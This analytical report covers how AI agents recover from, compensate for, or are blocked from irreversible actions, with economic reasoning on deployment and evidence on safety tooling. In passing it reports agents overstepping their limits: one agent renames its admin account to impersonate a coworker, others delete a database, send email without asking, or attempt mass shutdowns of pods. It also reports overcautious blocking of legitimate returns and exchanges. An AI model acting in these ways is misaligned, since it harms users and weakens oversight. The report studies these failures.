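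1. Each time the model is about to produce its next output, the software records the conversation so far and the changes to files in the agent's workspace.
2. If the agent makes no further progress, it can call for a rewind. The software lists the checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
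4. The software reverses later edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones. It also cuts the conversation back to the same point.
5. The software adds the note to the shortened conversation, and the agent continues from there. It doesn't repeat the steps before the checkpoint, because their results come from the record.

One test task shows why rewinding can work better than carrying on or starting over. An agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing six that had been deliberately damaged. It repaired the program but ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent later made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it met only nine of the ten requirements. Another version started from scratch after each failure,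 which restored the original files but lost the finished repair, and it never succeeded in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue tool and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks of this kind, using the model GPT-5.4. The agent succeeded on 62.2% of tasks when it could only carry on and 87.8% when it could rewind. In a separate test, they took 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from the same point. It recovered in 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

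They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

An agent whose conversation was rewound but whose files were not restored did worse than one that never rewound. This is plausible, since the first agent was working from an outdated description of its files. Adding a feature that rewinds only the conversation could therefore make an agent less reliable.

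The improvement may be smaller in ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse. After every attempt, the agent also learned the first requirement it had failed, whereas an operator may not know that anything is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

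Rollback also does little if the agent then makes the same decision again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to analyse the records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In the model's analysis, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The note in AgentRewind is meant to prevent such repetition, which may be why removing it did so much harm.

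### Offsetting what nobody can restore

Restoring a checkpoint on the agent's computer won't cancel a flight the agent has booked, so actions on other companies' systems need compensating actions. The idea comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and a long one can delay everyone else who needs the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

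The system can't simply restore the old data, because other people may have acted on the agent's early steps. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as undoing the meaning of a transaction while leaving intact the effects of other transactions that relied on it. Suppose an agent reserves the last seat on a flight, so another traveller books a later flight. Cancelling the agent's reservation frees the seat, but the other traveller is still booked on the later flight. The result is consistent, though it may differ from what would have happened if the agent had never reserved the seat.

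Suppose a consultant asks an agent to arrange a visit to a client. The agent reserves a seat, charges $400 to the company's card and emails the client the arrival time. Before each step, the program that runs the agent records what the agent is about to do and how to offset it. The email then bounces because the client's contact has left the firm.

The program, or a person, first has to decide whether to go forward or back. If the address merely contained a typing error, the agent should correct it and send the email again, since cancelling a good flight would be a waste. But here the meeting is off, so the program works back through the completed steps:

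| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a seat | Cancel the reservation | The airline's record of the cancellation |
| Charge $400 | Refund $340 | A $60 fee and two entries on the statement |
| Email the client | None, because nobody received it | A bounced message |

Compensating actions usually run in the reverse order of the original steps, so an agent that reserved a seat and then charged a card would refund the card before cancelling the seat. But an airline may refund only cancelled tickets, in which case the agent would have to cancel first. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, notes that the order doesn't have to be the exact reverse of the original and that some steps may run at the same time.

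The example would be harder if the email service had stopped responding instead of returning the message. It would be unclear whether the client had received it, so the program would need to check before sending it again. If the client had read it, the compensating action would be a second email saying that nobody is coming.

Garcia-Molina and Salem could rely on one database system to carry out every step, but an agent's steps run at an airline, a card company and an email provider, none of which is responsible for the others' steps. If the airline's cancellation service is down, the program has to keep trying and eventually alert a person. It also has to keep its record of completed steps where a crash or a rollback can't erase it.

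Builders can make recovery easier by leaving the hardest-to-reverse steps until last, as Zhai and colleagues suggest. If the agent had emailed the client first and then found no flight, the client would have been expecting somebody who wasn't coming. Waiting also has economic value because it keeps options open.

Compensation also helps when an operator changes their mind, for example if the consultant asks for Tuesday instead of Monday after the agent has booked a flight. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returning to the point just before it, and offsetting any actions that need it. The agent can then keep the flight searches and the visa check instead of starting again.

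In 1,008 simulated runs, agents using the model DeepSeek-V3 handled a new request partway through a task in different ways. A separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that returned to the earliest conflict with the new request averaged 3.07, about the same as the 3.17 for agents that started again, but they discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4. Agents that ignored the request scored 1.99.

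The saving looks large partly because the new request always arrived right after the first hard-to-reverse action, when there was little to discard. In simulations where it arrived after all the hard-to-reverse actions, the figures were 2.1 and 7.7 steps. The quality of the result also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, going back to the point of conflict scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the request (2.08), while starting again scored 2.48.

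### Refusing what has no way back

Software could also check for a way back before the agent acts and refuse the action if it finds none. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that does this. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses or offsets it and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, the software searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would lead back, and gives each step a score from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (exact recovery). The lowest score counts for the whole sequence:

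$$\phi = \min(\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots, \phi_n)$$

If the steps score 0.99, 0.86 and 0, the sequence scores 0. The software blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete sequence.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models that had done best without the system lost points.

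The system performed worst in the shop, where it lowered the scores of five of the six models. One of the five fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The system had blocked that model 150 times from returning goods that customers had received and 103 times from exchanging them, because it classed both actions as irreversible. An action can be hard to reverse and still be what the customer wants, so a rule based only on reversibility will block legitimate work.

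The gains on airline tasks may not come from knowing how to reverse actions either. When Kang and colleagues removed so many entries that the software refused almost every change, its score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Refusing the customer's request may often have been the right answer in these tasks. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the system prevented, and the researchers never ran the recovery sequences to see whether they worked.

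Tests of recovery are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., June 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next, such as preferences, permissions and unfinished tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it required. The review isn't exhaustive, but it deliberately searched for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to make such work seem rarer than it is. AgentRewind, published two months later, does report success rates, but for files and conversations within a single task.

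### How undo fails

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Zhuang and colleagues say it can't reverse network requests or changes in outside services. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the office chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's files and conversation would not change the account's name back.

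A restored agent may also repeat something it has already done. If the consultant's agent returns to a checkpoint from before the booking, its conversation no longer contains the booking, so it may reserve a second seat and charge another $400. AgentRewind doesn't repeat steps from before the checkpoint, but the agent is about to redo the steps that came after it. The agent's only warning may be a note that the model wrote, which may leave out the payment.

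Payment services often guard against duplicate charges with a key, a unique label that the customer's software attaches to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result instead of charging again. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this protection can fail with agents, because the model writes the request anew each time. It might choose a flight at a different price, which would change any key the software derives from the request's details. It would be safer for the surrounding program to assign one key to "the flight for this trip" and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

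Rollback can also destroy work done after the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, added another person's change and then restored the old copy. The other person's change was lost in all eight trials. Software that compared the versions could remove only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

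All of this assumes that somebody has classified the action correctly. Many toolmakers provide hints about whether a tool only reads data, can destroy it or reaches outside systems. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their five classes, the result differed from their own registry for 118 of 481 tools. The hints were usually more cautious, but ten tools classified as irreversible in the registry had hints describing them as read-only. If a builder required approval for everything from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would let 20 tools run without approval that would need it under the registry's classification.

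The registry isn't a reliable standard either. AI helped to draft it. Sufi later reviewed 148 of its entries, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and the new ratings matched the registry's for only 75 entries and were higher for 67. A label that is right in general can also be wrong in a particular situation. The registry lists saving a version in Git as restorable, and the recommended undo command worked in ordinary cases. But during a merge of two versions, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished.

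A backup helps only if someone notices the damage in time. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Other damage can stay hidden for weeks. Suppose a company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, and an agent shifts the dates of some repeat bookings by a month. If the first customer complains 45 days after the change, every remaining backup contains the wrong dates. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions likewise helps only customers who notice the deletion within that time.

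Noticing earlier doesn't always make recovery simple. If the complaint comes on day 20, a clean backup still exists, but restoring the whole backup would erase 20 days of new bookings. The company would instead have to copy the old dates from the backup into only the affected rows, leaving alone any that customers had since changed themselves. To do this, it needs a record of which rows the agent changed, which the agent's builder must have started keeping before anything went wrong.

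## How should irreversibility affect the decision to deploy?

Some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone, however good the backups are, so its builder has to allow for them before deploying it. In 1974 economists showed that people approve too many irreversible acts if they ignore what they could learn by waiting. A builder could easily make this mistake by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and deploying if the total is positive.

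### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made the argument about developing wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made it about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

In the simplest version, which Fisher (1997) restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how much the land is worth developed (*D*) and preserved (*P*). A planner who has waited can then choose the better use, and the value of being able to do so is

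$$E[\max(D, P)] - \max(E[D],\, E[P])$$

where *E* means the average over all the possibilities. Suppose the land will be worth 100 if developed, and either 200 or 20 if preserved, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 110 on average, so a planner who had to settle the matter today would preserve the land and expect 110. A planner who can learn first will get 200 half the time and 100 the other half, or 150 on average. Learning is therefore worth 40, and developing the land now would throw that 40 away.

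The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts had made this substitution.

Waiting to make an irreversible decision has extra value only if the planner will learn something that could change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, points out that the prospect of learning shouldn't affect a decision that no finding could show to be wrong. A builder who delays deploying an agent for a month to hold meetings, without testing anything, has probably gained very little.

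Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms mostly can't recover what they invest but can often delay investing. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one item a year, which sells for 100 this year and then for either 150 or 50 forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in 1,100 on average in today's money, for a profit of 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, and its expected profit is about 295 in today's money. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm that invests uses up the option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost.

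### One-way and two-way doors

Managers usually learn this idea from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In his 2015 letter to shareholders, reprinted by Retail Week, he calls irreversible decisions one-way doors and says companies should make them slowly and after much consultation. He says most decisions are reversible, calls these two-way doors, and wants capable individuals or small groups to make them quickly. He worries that large organisations use the slow process for nearly everything and so invent less. In the next year's letter, on Amazon's website, he says people should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like. Gupta (2017), in Fortune, summarises the idea as "Any decision can be undone", which leaves out the one-way doors.

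Bezos's distinction is easy to remember, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or whether people would learn anything by waiting. It can also mislead people into treating an agent's deployment as a two-way door because the company can switch the agent off at any time. Switching off PocketOS's agent would not have brought back the database. A builder therefore has to ask which irreversible actions an agent could take before anyone switches it off.

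### A worked decision

Suppose an agent would earn the booking company $15,000 a month for the next 12 months. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause a single loss, *L*. The company can deploy it now or first try it on a test copy for a month. The trial earns nothing, but it reveals the flaw if there is one, and the company then shelves the agent.

After a successful trial, the agent has 11 months left and earns 165. The trial is therefore worth 0.9 × 165 = 148.5. Deploying at once is worth 180 − 0.1*L*.

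| Loss if the agent is flawed | Deploy at once | Wait a month, learn nothing, then deploy | One-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 175 | 160 | 148.5 |
| 315 | 148.5 | 133.5 | 148.5 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 65 | 148.5 |

Deploying at once is better if the loss would be below 315, and the trial is better if it would be above. Waiting without learning always costs 15. The comparison between deploying at once and running the trial comes down to whether

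$$15 > 0.1 \times (L - 165)$$

The left side is the first month's earnings. The right side is the chance of a flaw times the company's net loss if there is one, which is the loss minus the earnings from the other 11 months. This follows Graham-Tomasi's general rule that the early benefits of an irreversible decision must exceed the expected loss in the cases where people would reverse it if they could.

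If the loss is 1,000, learning is worth 83.5, the difference between the trial and a month's wait that reveals nothing. The trial beats deploying at once by 68.5, because it also gives up a month's earnings. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the option values of environmental economics and investment theory are related but distinct, although Fisher had argued that they are formally equivalent. The environmental option value measures the value of learning for someone who has already waited (83.5 here), and the investment option value measures the net gain from waiting (68.5).

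The break-even point of 315 depends on several assumptions. The agent goes on earning after the loss, the trial never misses a flaw, and the month spent on the trial comes out of a fixed 12 months. Changing any of these moves the break-even point:

| Assumption | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| As above | 315 |
| A flawed agent causes the loss immediately and earns nothing | 135 |
| The agent earns for 12 months whenever it starts | 180 |
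| The trial finds only half of flaws | 465 |

The calculation also leaves out interest and assumes that the 10% is known and that the company can survive the loss. If losing 1,000 would bankrupt the company, the true cost is higher than 1,000.

If the flaw would cost only 50, the company would do better to use the flawed agent and earn the remaining 165 than to shelve it. That raises the value of the trial from 148.5 to 160, which is still less than the 175 from deploying at once.

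Reversibility affects the decision by changing *L*. The same flaw might cause a loss of 1,000 if it destroys the only copy of the bookings, but only 50 if last night's backup is intact. If the backup reliably reduced the loss this much, the company could skip the trial and gain 175 instead of 148.5. The backup is therefore worth 26.5, even though there is only a 10% chance of needing it.

### Learning while limiting the loss

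Some flaws appear only in real use, not in a test copy. A company can look for these by staging access, giving the agent a small share of the work first. Graham-Tomasi's model supports starting small. When planners can develop part of the land, and each further piece adds less benefit, those who expect to learn develop less of it at first.

Suppose the company lets the agent handle a tenth of its customers for a month. The agent earns 1.5 that month instead of 15, and a flaw causes a tenth of the full loss. If a month is long enough to reveal any flaw, this plan is worth 150 − 0.01*L*. For a loss of 1,000, that is 140, which is nearly as good as a perfect trial on a test copy and much better than the 80 from deploying at once.

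But staging limits the damage only if the damage depends on how many customers the agent serves. An agent that serves one customer can still destroy everyone's bookings if it has a password to the whole database. The company would have to put the first tenth of its customers in a separate database, or give the agent access to only those customers' records.

A spending limit caps the loss directly. If the agent can lose at most 200 before a person reviews its account, the loss stays below 315, and deploying immediately is worth at least 160. The limit has to apply to total spending, because a limit of 10 on each payment does not prevent an agent from making 100 mistaken payments.

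Delaying deletions gives people time to discover a mistake after the agent has acted. If people noticed and canceled 80% of disastrous deletions before they took effect, the expected loss from a flawed agent would fall from 1,000 to 200, and the company could again deploy at once for 160.

All these measures can apply to only some of an agent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, want stricter limits on deleting a database than on flagging an entry in it. An agent can therefore start all its reversible work on the first day, while its builder keeps testing the rest.

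### Rare losses and shared mistakes

Irreversible actions can account for most of an agent's expected cost even if they rarely go wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small mistakes a year, which cost $20 each to repair, and has a 1% chance each year of destroying data worth $5 million. The small mistakes cost $20,000 a year and the rare one costs $50,000 a year on average, or 71% of the total. But in 99 years out of 100, the company's accounts would show only the $20,000. A developer who relied on the accounts might spend months halving the small mistakes, which would save $10,000 a year, when removing the agent's permission to delete that data would save an average of $50,000 a year.

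Many companies may run copies of one agent on the same underlying model, so the copies can share a flaw. Suppose 100 companies each face a 1% chance of losing a database this year. If the failures are independent, the companies will lose one database a year on average, and more than five in fewer than one year in 1,000. If the failures all come from one flaw that affects every copy at once, the companies will lose no databases in 99 years out of 100 and 100 databases in the other. The average is the same, but a hosting company with enough staff to restore five databases in a week would cope in the first case and be overwhelmed in the second when the 100 losses came.

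On the other hand, a shared flaw makes it more useful to deploy the copies in stages. If the failures were independent, a disaster at one company would reveal little about the other 99. If they share a cause, the other companies can learn from the first disaster, provided that they haven't started yet or can stop in time. Staging doesn't help if the trigger reaches every copy at once, as a faulty update to the model might.

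### When waiting is the mistake

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change. Waiting for better science could avoid irrecoverable spending, but it also allows more irreversible warming. The booking company might permanently lose customers while its date fault goes unrepaired. If a month's delay caused a lasting loss of 60, the break-even point in the worked decision would rise from 315 to 915.

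Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A company cannot recover the month it spends on a trial, for example. The calculation therefore depends on the size of the losses on each side rather than on which side is irreversible.

The prospect of learning more isn't always a reason to commit less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the 1974 result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A company that needs the agent's earnings to pay its staff next month is in roughly that position.

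The value of waiting may also matter less than getting the basic figures right. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same is probably true of agents. A company that estimates a loss at 200 when it is 2,000 will make a worse mistake than one that ignores the value of waiting.

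A more serious difficulty is that nobody may know the probability of a flaw. The OECD chapter replies that waiting can reveal the probabilities too, though it leaves open how far this approach can deal with such cases. A builder can also turn the calculation round and ask how likely a flaw would have to be to justify the trial. If *p* is the probability of a flaw, deploying at once is better when

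$$p < \frac{15}{L - 165}$$

For losses below 180, deploying at once is better even if the flaw is certain, because the agent earns more than it loses. For a loss of 1,000, the threshold for *p*, the chance of a flaw, is 1.8%, and a builder may have enough evidence to judge whether *p* is above or below that. For a loss of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.15%, and hardly anyone could say whether a new agent's chance of a hidden flaw is 0.1% or 0.3%. Estimating *p* therefore matters most for medium-sized losses. For the largest losses, a flat rule against giving the agent the permission is easier to defend than a calculation based on a guess.

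### How people respond to irreversible actions

In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen studied whether people trust an agent less when they can't undo its actions. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each gave the agent OpenClaw five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account. They rated each task from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

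| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

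Trust was lowest for the email, although the researchers considered the assignment more important. Most students rated the email itself as adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where people accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

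Delegation regret also followed reversible actions. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it, though they could easily have deleted the file.

The study shows that high stakes alone didn't reduce trust, but it can't show that irreversibility did. The researchers labelled both the email and the assignment check as irreversible, but the students reacted to them very differently. The agent sent the email itself, whereas it only advised on which file to submit, so the student could check the answer before acting. The email also went to another person. Pochampally and colleagues say that an experiment would have to vary reversibility and visibility separately to find out which matters.

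The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the student first. The researchers expect that people with real accounts, or with less technical knowledge, would object even more strongly, which is plausible but untested. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a person's trust in one agent varies with what it is about to do. The ratings themselves probably won't carry over to professional developers, and the researchers suggest that people may judge code differently because they can inspect it line by line.

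Students who want an agent to ask first may still approve its mistakes when it asks, as most of Anthropic's testers did. People may also want to keep a decision open when that does them no good, as Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found in *Decisions and Revisions*.

In one experiment, Harvard students on a photography course printed two of their own photographs and gave one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to decide for good. Several days later, the students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept than the students who could. Only one student swapped. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, didn't expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

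Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that students who knew their choice was final had chosen more carefully. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it had barely changed their ranking. When the researchers described this experiment to other people, most said they would prefer the version that allowed an exchange.

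Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people look for the good points of something they can't change, but keep evaluating something they can. According to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, later studies also found that people were less satisfied with reversible decisions, because being able to reverse them drew attention to aspects of the options that made people less happy with their choice.

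These experiments measured how much students liked a photograph or a poster, not whether they had chosen well. They give a company no reason to make its decisions about agents irreversible, because preventing data loss matters more than keeping staff content. The mechanism may still matter when a company evaluates an agent. If it applies there, a team that can still reject the agent will look harder for the faults a trial is meant to find. A team that has committed to the agent may come to like it more even though it is no better. The company would then learn more from counting failures than from asking the team whether it is satisfied.

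## How do safety tools change the way teams work?

In the worked decision, a reliable backup reduced the damage from a mistake, so it made sense for the booking company to deploy its agent at once instead of testing it for a month. Many supporters of safety tooling (sandboxes, permission rules, automated reviewers, logs, backups and rollback) hope it will change teams' behavior in this way. They claim that when recovery is easy and an agent's limits are firm, a team can delegate more, release software more often and save its attention for the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced a sandbox for Claude Code, makes a similar claim that boundaries set in advance improve both security and autonomy.

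A safety tool can change some parts of how a team works without changing others. If the booking company can restore its test database in ten minutes, a mistake there does little harm, so the developer can delegate jobs that once seemed too risky. If a sandbox keeps the agent away from the live bookings, the agent needs to interrupt the developer less often. The developer can see from a log which command shifted the dates. Shared team rules can replace each developer's private habits. Wu and colleagues recommend this because developers differ so much in how much freedom they give agents. If a fault is easy to repair and managers don't punish anyone for it, people may be less afraid to report it. A company can set up backups in a day, but persuading people that they can safely admit a mistake will probably take much longer.

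### Small releases and error budgets

These ideas come from software operations, the work of keeping a live service running. Teams once put months of changes into one large release, and when it failed they had to search thousands of lines for the cause. A team that changes 20 lines at a time has far less to search and can usually restore the old version within minutes. Each release is also less risky, so the team can release more often.

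Google's reliability engineers turned this reasoning into a rule, which they describe in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). A team first decides how reliable its service needs to be. The failures that this target allows are the error budget:

$$\text{error budget} = (1 - \text{target}) \times \text{period}$$

An uptime target of 99.9% over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Developers can keep releasing changes while some of that time remains. If outages use it up, they can release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. This rule gives developers who want to change the service and engineers who want to keep it stable less reason to argue over each release.

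An error budget is designed to let teams turn extra safety into extra speed. If better rollback cuts a typical outage from 20 minutes to four, the team can have ten outages a month instead of two and still meet its reliability target. Customers get new features sooner, with about as much downtime as before. Google accepts this because most users can't tell a very reliable service from an extremely reliable one.

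The same rule would suit an agent's failed tests and faulty releases, because the company can recover from them and start the next month with a new budget. It doesn't suit irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of the bookings. That action needs a fixed limit, because a new budget won't bring the bookings back.

The book also recommends a blameless review after each serious outage. Reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for the conditions that let the failure happen. At PocketOS, reviewers would ask why a token created for managing web addresses could delete a database, and would spend little time on who had left it in a file.

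### What can the DORA surveys show?

The best-known evidence on release speed and stability comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It measures throughput (how quickly and often teams release changes) and instability (how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) sorts respondents into seven groups. Two groups, together about 40% of respondents, do well on both measures, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

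The survey shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team would stay stable if it sped up. Suppose one team releases ten times a day and 2% of its changes fail, while another releases once a month and 10% fail. The first team may have excellent automatic tests, and if the second copied its pace without them, it could well do worse than before. DORA also cites one of its groups as a warning about speed without stability, although it describes that group's teams as releasing slowly.

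DORA's findings on AI give less support to the idea that teams can move faster without losing stability. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and tend to put stability second.

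DORA's findings compare people who answered one survey. DORA estimates how two people would differ if they had the same traits, environment and processes but one used AI more. But it can adjust only for what it measured, and a team with an unstable service might use AI to help repair it. DORA calls the survey a snapshot and says it can't tell from its data why some relationships changed between 2024 and 2025 while others did not.

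Among respondents, 24% said they trusted the quality of AI output a lot or a great deal, 46% somewhat, and 30% little or not at all. DORA's measure of AI adoption combines this trust with how much people rely on AI and how often they turn to it first. High adopters by this measure therefore tend to trust AI more, and they also report more instability. We would expect this if trust led people to check AI output less, but DORA didn't measure checking.

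DORA tested the argument that instability matters less when AI helps teams repair faults quickly. If that were true, instability should do less harm to heavy users of AI, but DORA found no sign of this. Instability still went with more burnout and worse products. However, teams that use AI heavily don't necessarily recover well from faults. More relevantly, Google Cloud reports that AI-assisted teams perform better when they use rollback often, and that AI helps products more when teams work in small batches. Frequent rollback is hard to interpret, though. It may mean that a team notices faults early or that it releases many bad changes. Good management could also explain both a team's good rollback and its good results.

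The 2025 survey also provides little evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode where it works with little supervision. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents now use agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier.

DORA's June 2026 report on the return from investing in AI, as summarised in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), describes an early dip in productivity and stability. It attributes the dip to the time people need to learn, the extra code they have to check, and testing and approval steps that can't keep up. It calls the dip normal and advises companies to budget for it. This may be good advice, but companies should also decide in advance when the dip ought to end, because otherwise they can mistake any fall in stability for a normal stage of progress.

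### Fewer prompts and more code changes

In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%. A sandbox limits which folders and internet addresses an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, even on programs the agent starts, and the operator gets a prompt when the agent tries to go beyond them.

This is good evidence that firm limits reduce interruptions. The remaining prompts may also deserve more attention, because they concern actions outside the sandbox. But Anthropic doesn't report whether its staff read those prompts more carefully or whether agents did less damage. Staff could also use the time they saved to run more agents. If one agent's prompts fell from 100 a day to 16, someone running six such agents would still get 96.

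The limits on agents are also sometimes weaker than they seem. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for limiting what agents can reach instead of relying on people to supervise them, but added that many of its most surprising security failures had occurred in this containment.

Anthropic also reports that, at companies on the Team and Enterprise plans that had adopted auto mode, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can review before adding it to the project. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier work, and it describes no control group.

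People who adopt auto mode could differ from other users even if auto mode had no effect. Suppose busy developers ship 20 pull requests a month and others ship 10. If half of auto mode's users are busy developers, its users average 15. If only a fifth of non-users are busy developers, non-users average 12. Auto mode's users then ship 25% more, although the tool hasn't changed anyone's output. Busy developers probably are more likely to adopt auto mode, because people who run agents all day have the most to gain from fewer prompts. Teams with good tests and backups may also be more willing to switch.

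Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the number of pull requests wouldn't show whether the work was safe. If the same share of changes caused harm as before, 25% more changes would cause 25% more harm. Harm per change would have to fall by 20% for total harm to stay level. More changes also mean more reviewing, and 69% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 comments by Google engineers and found that the time saved writing code often went into checking it. They advise managers not to measure productivity by the amount of code.

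Anthropic's customers offer a better argument for auto mode than the 25% figure. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether. If they would otherwise have done so, an automated reviewer could be an improvement even if a careful person would have caught more. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action, though this doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

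Auto mode also encourages the long unattended sessions in which an automated reviewer is most useful. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight. In a long session at Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent from shutting down programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running software) and from deleting training jobs on hundreds of processors. That was valuable, but to judge the overall benefit, we would need to know whether anyone would have left the agent alone for so long without the reviewer.

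Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees rather than leaving enthusiasts to opt in. Comparing the company's records of harm and output from before and after the change would therefore be more informative than comparing people who chose auto mode with those who didn't, although other things at the company may have changed at the same time.

### Do safeguards make people take more risks?

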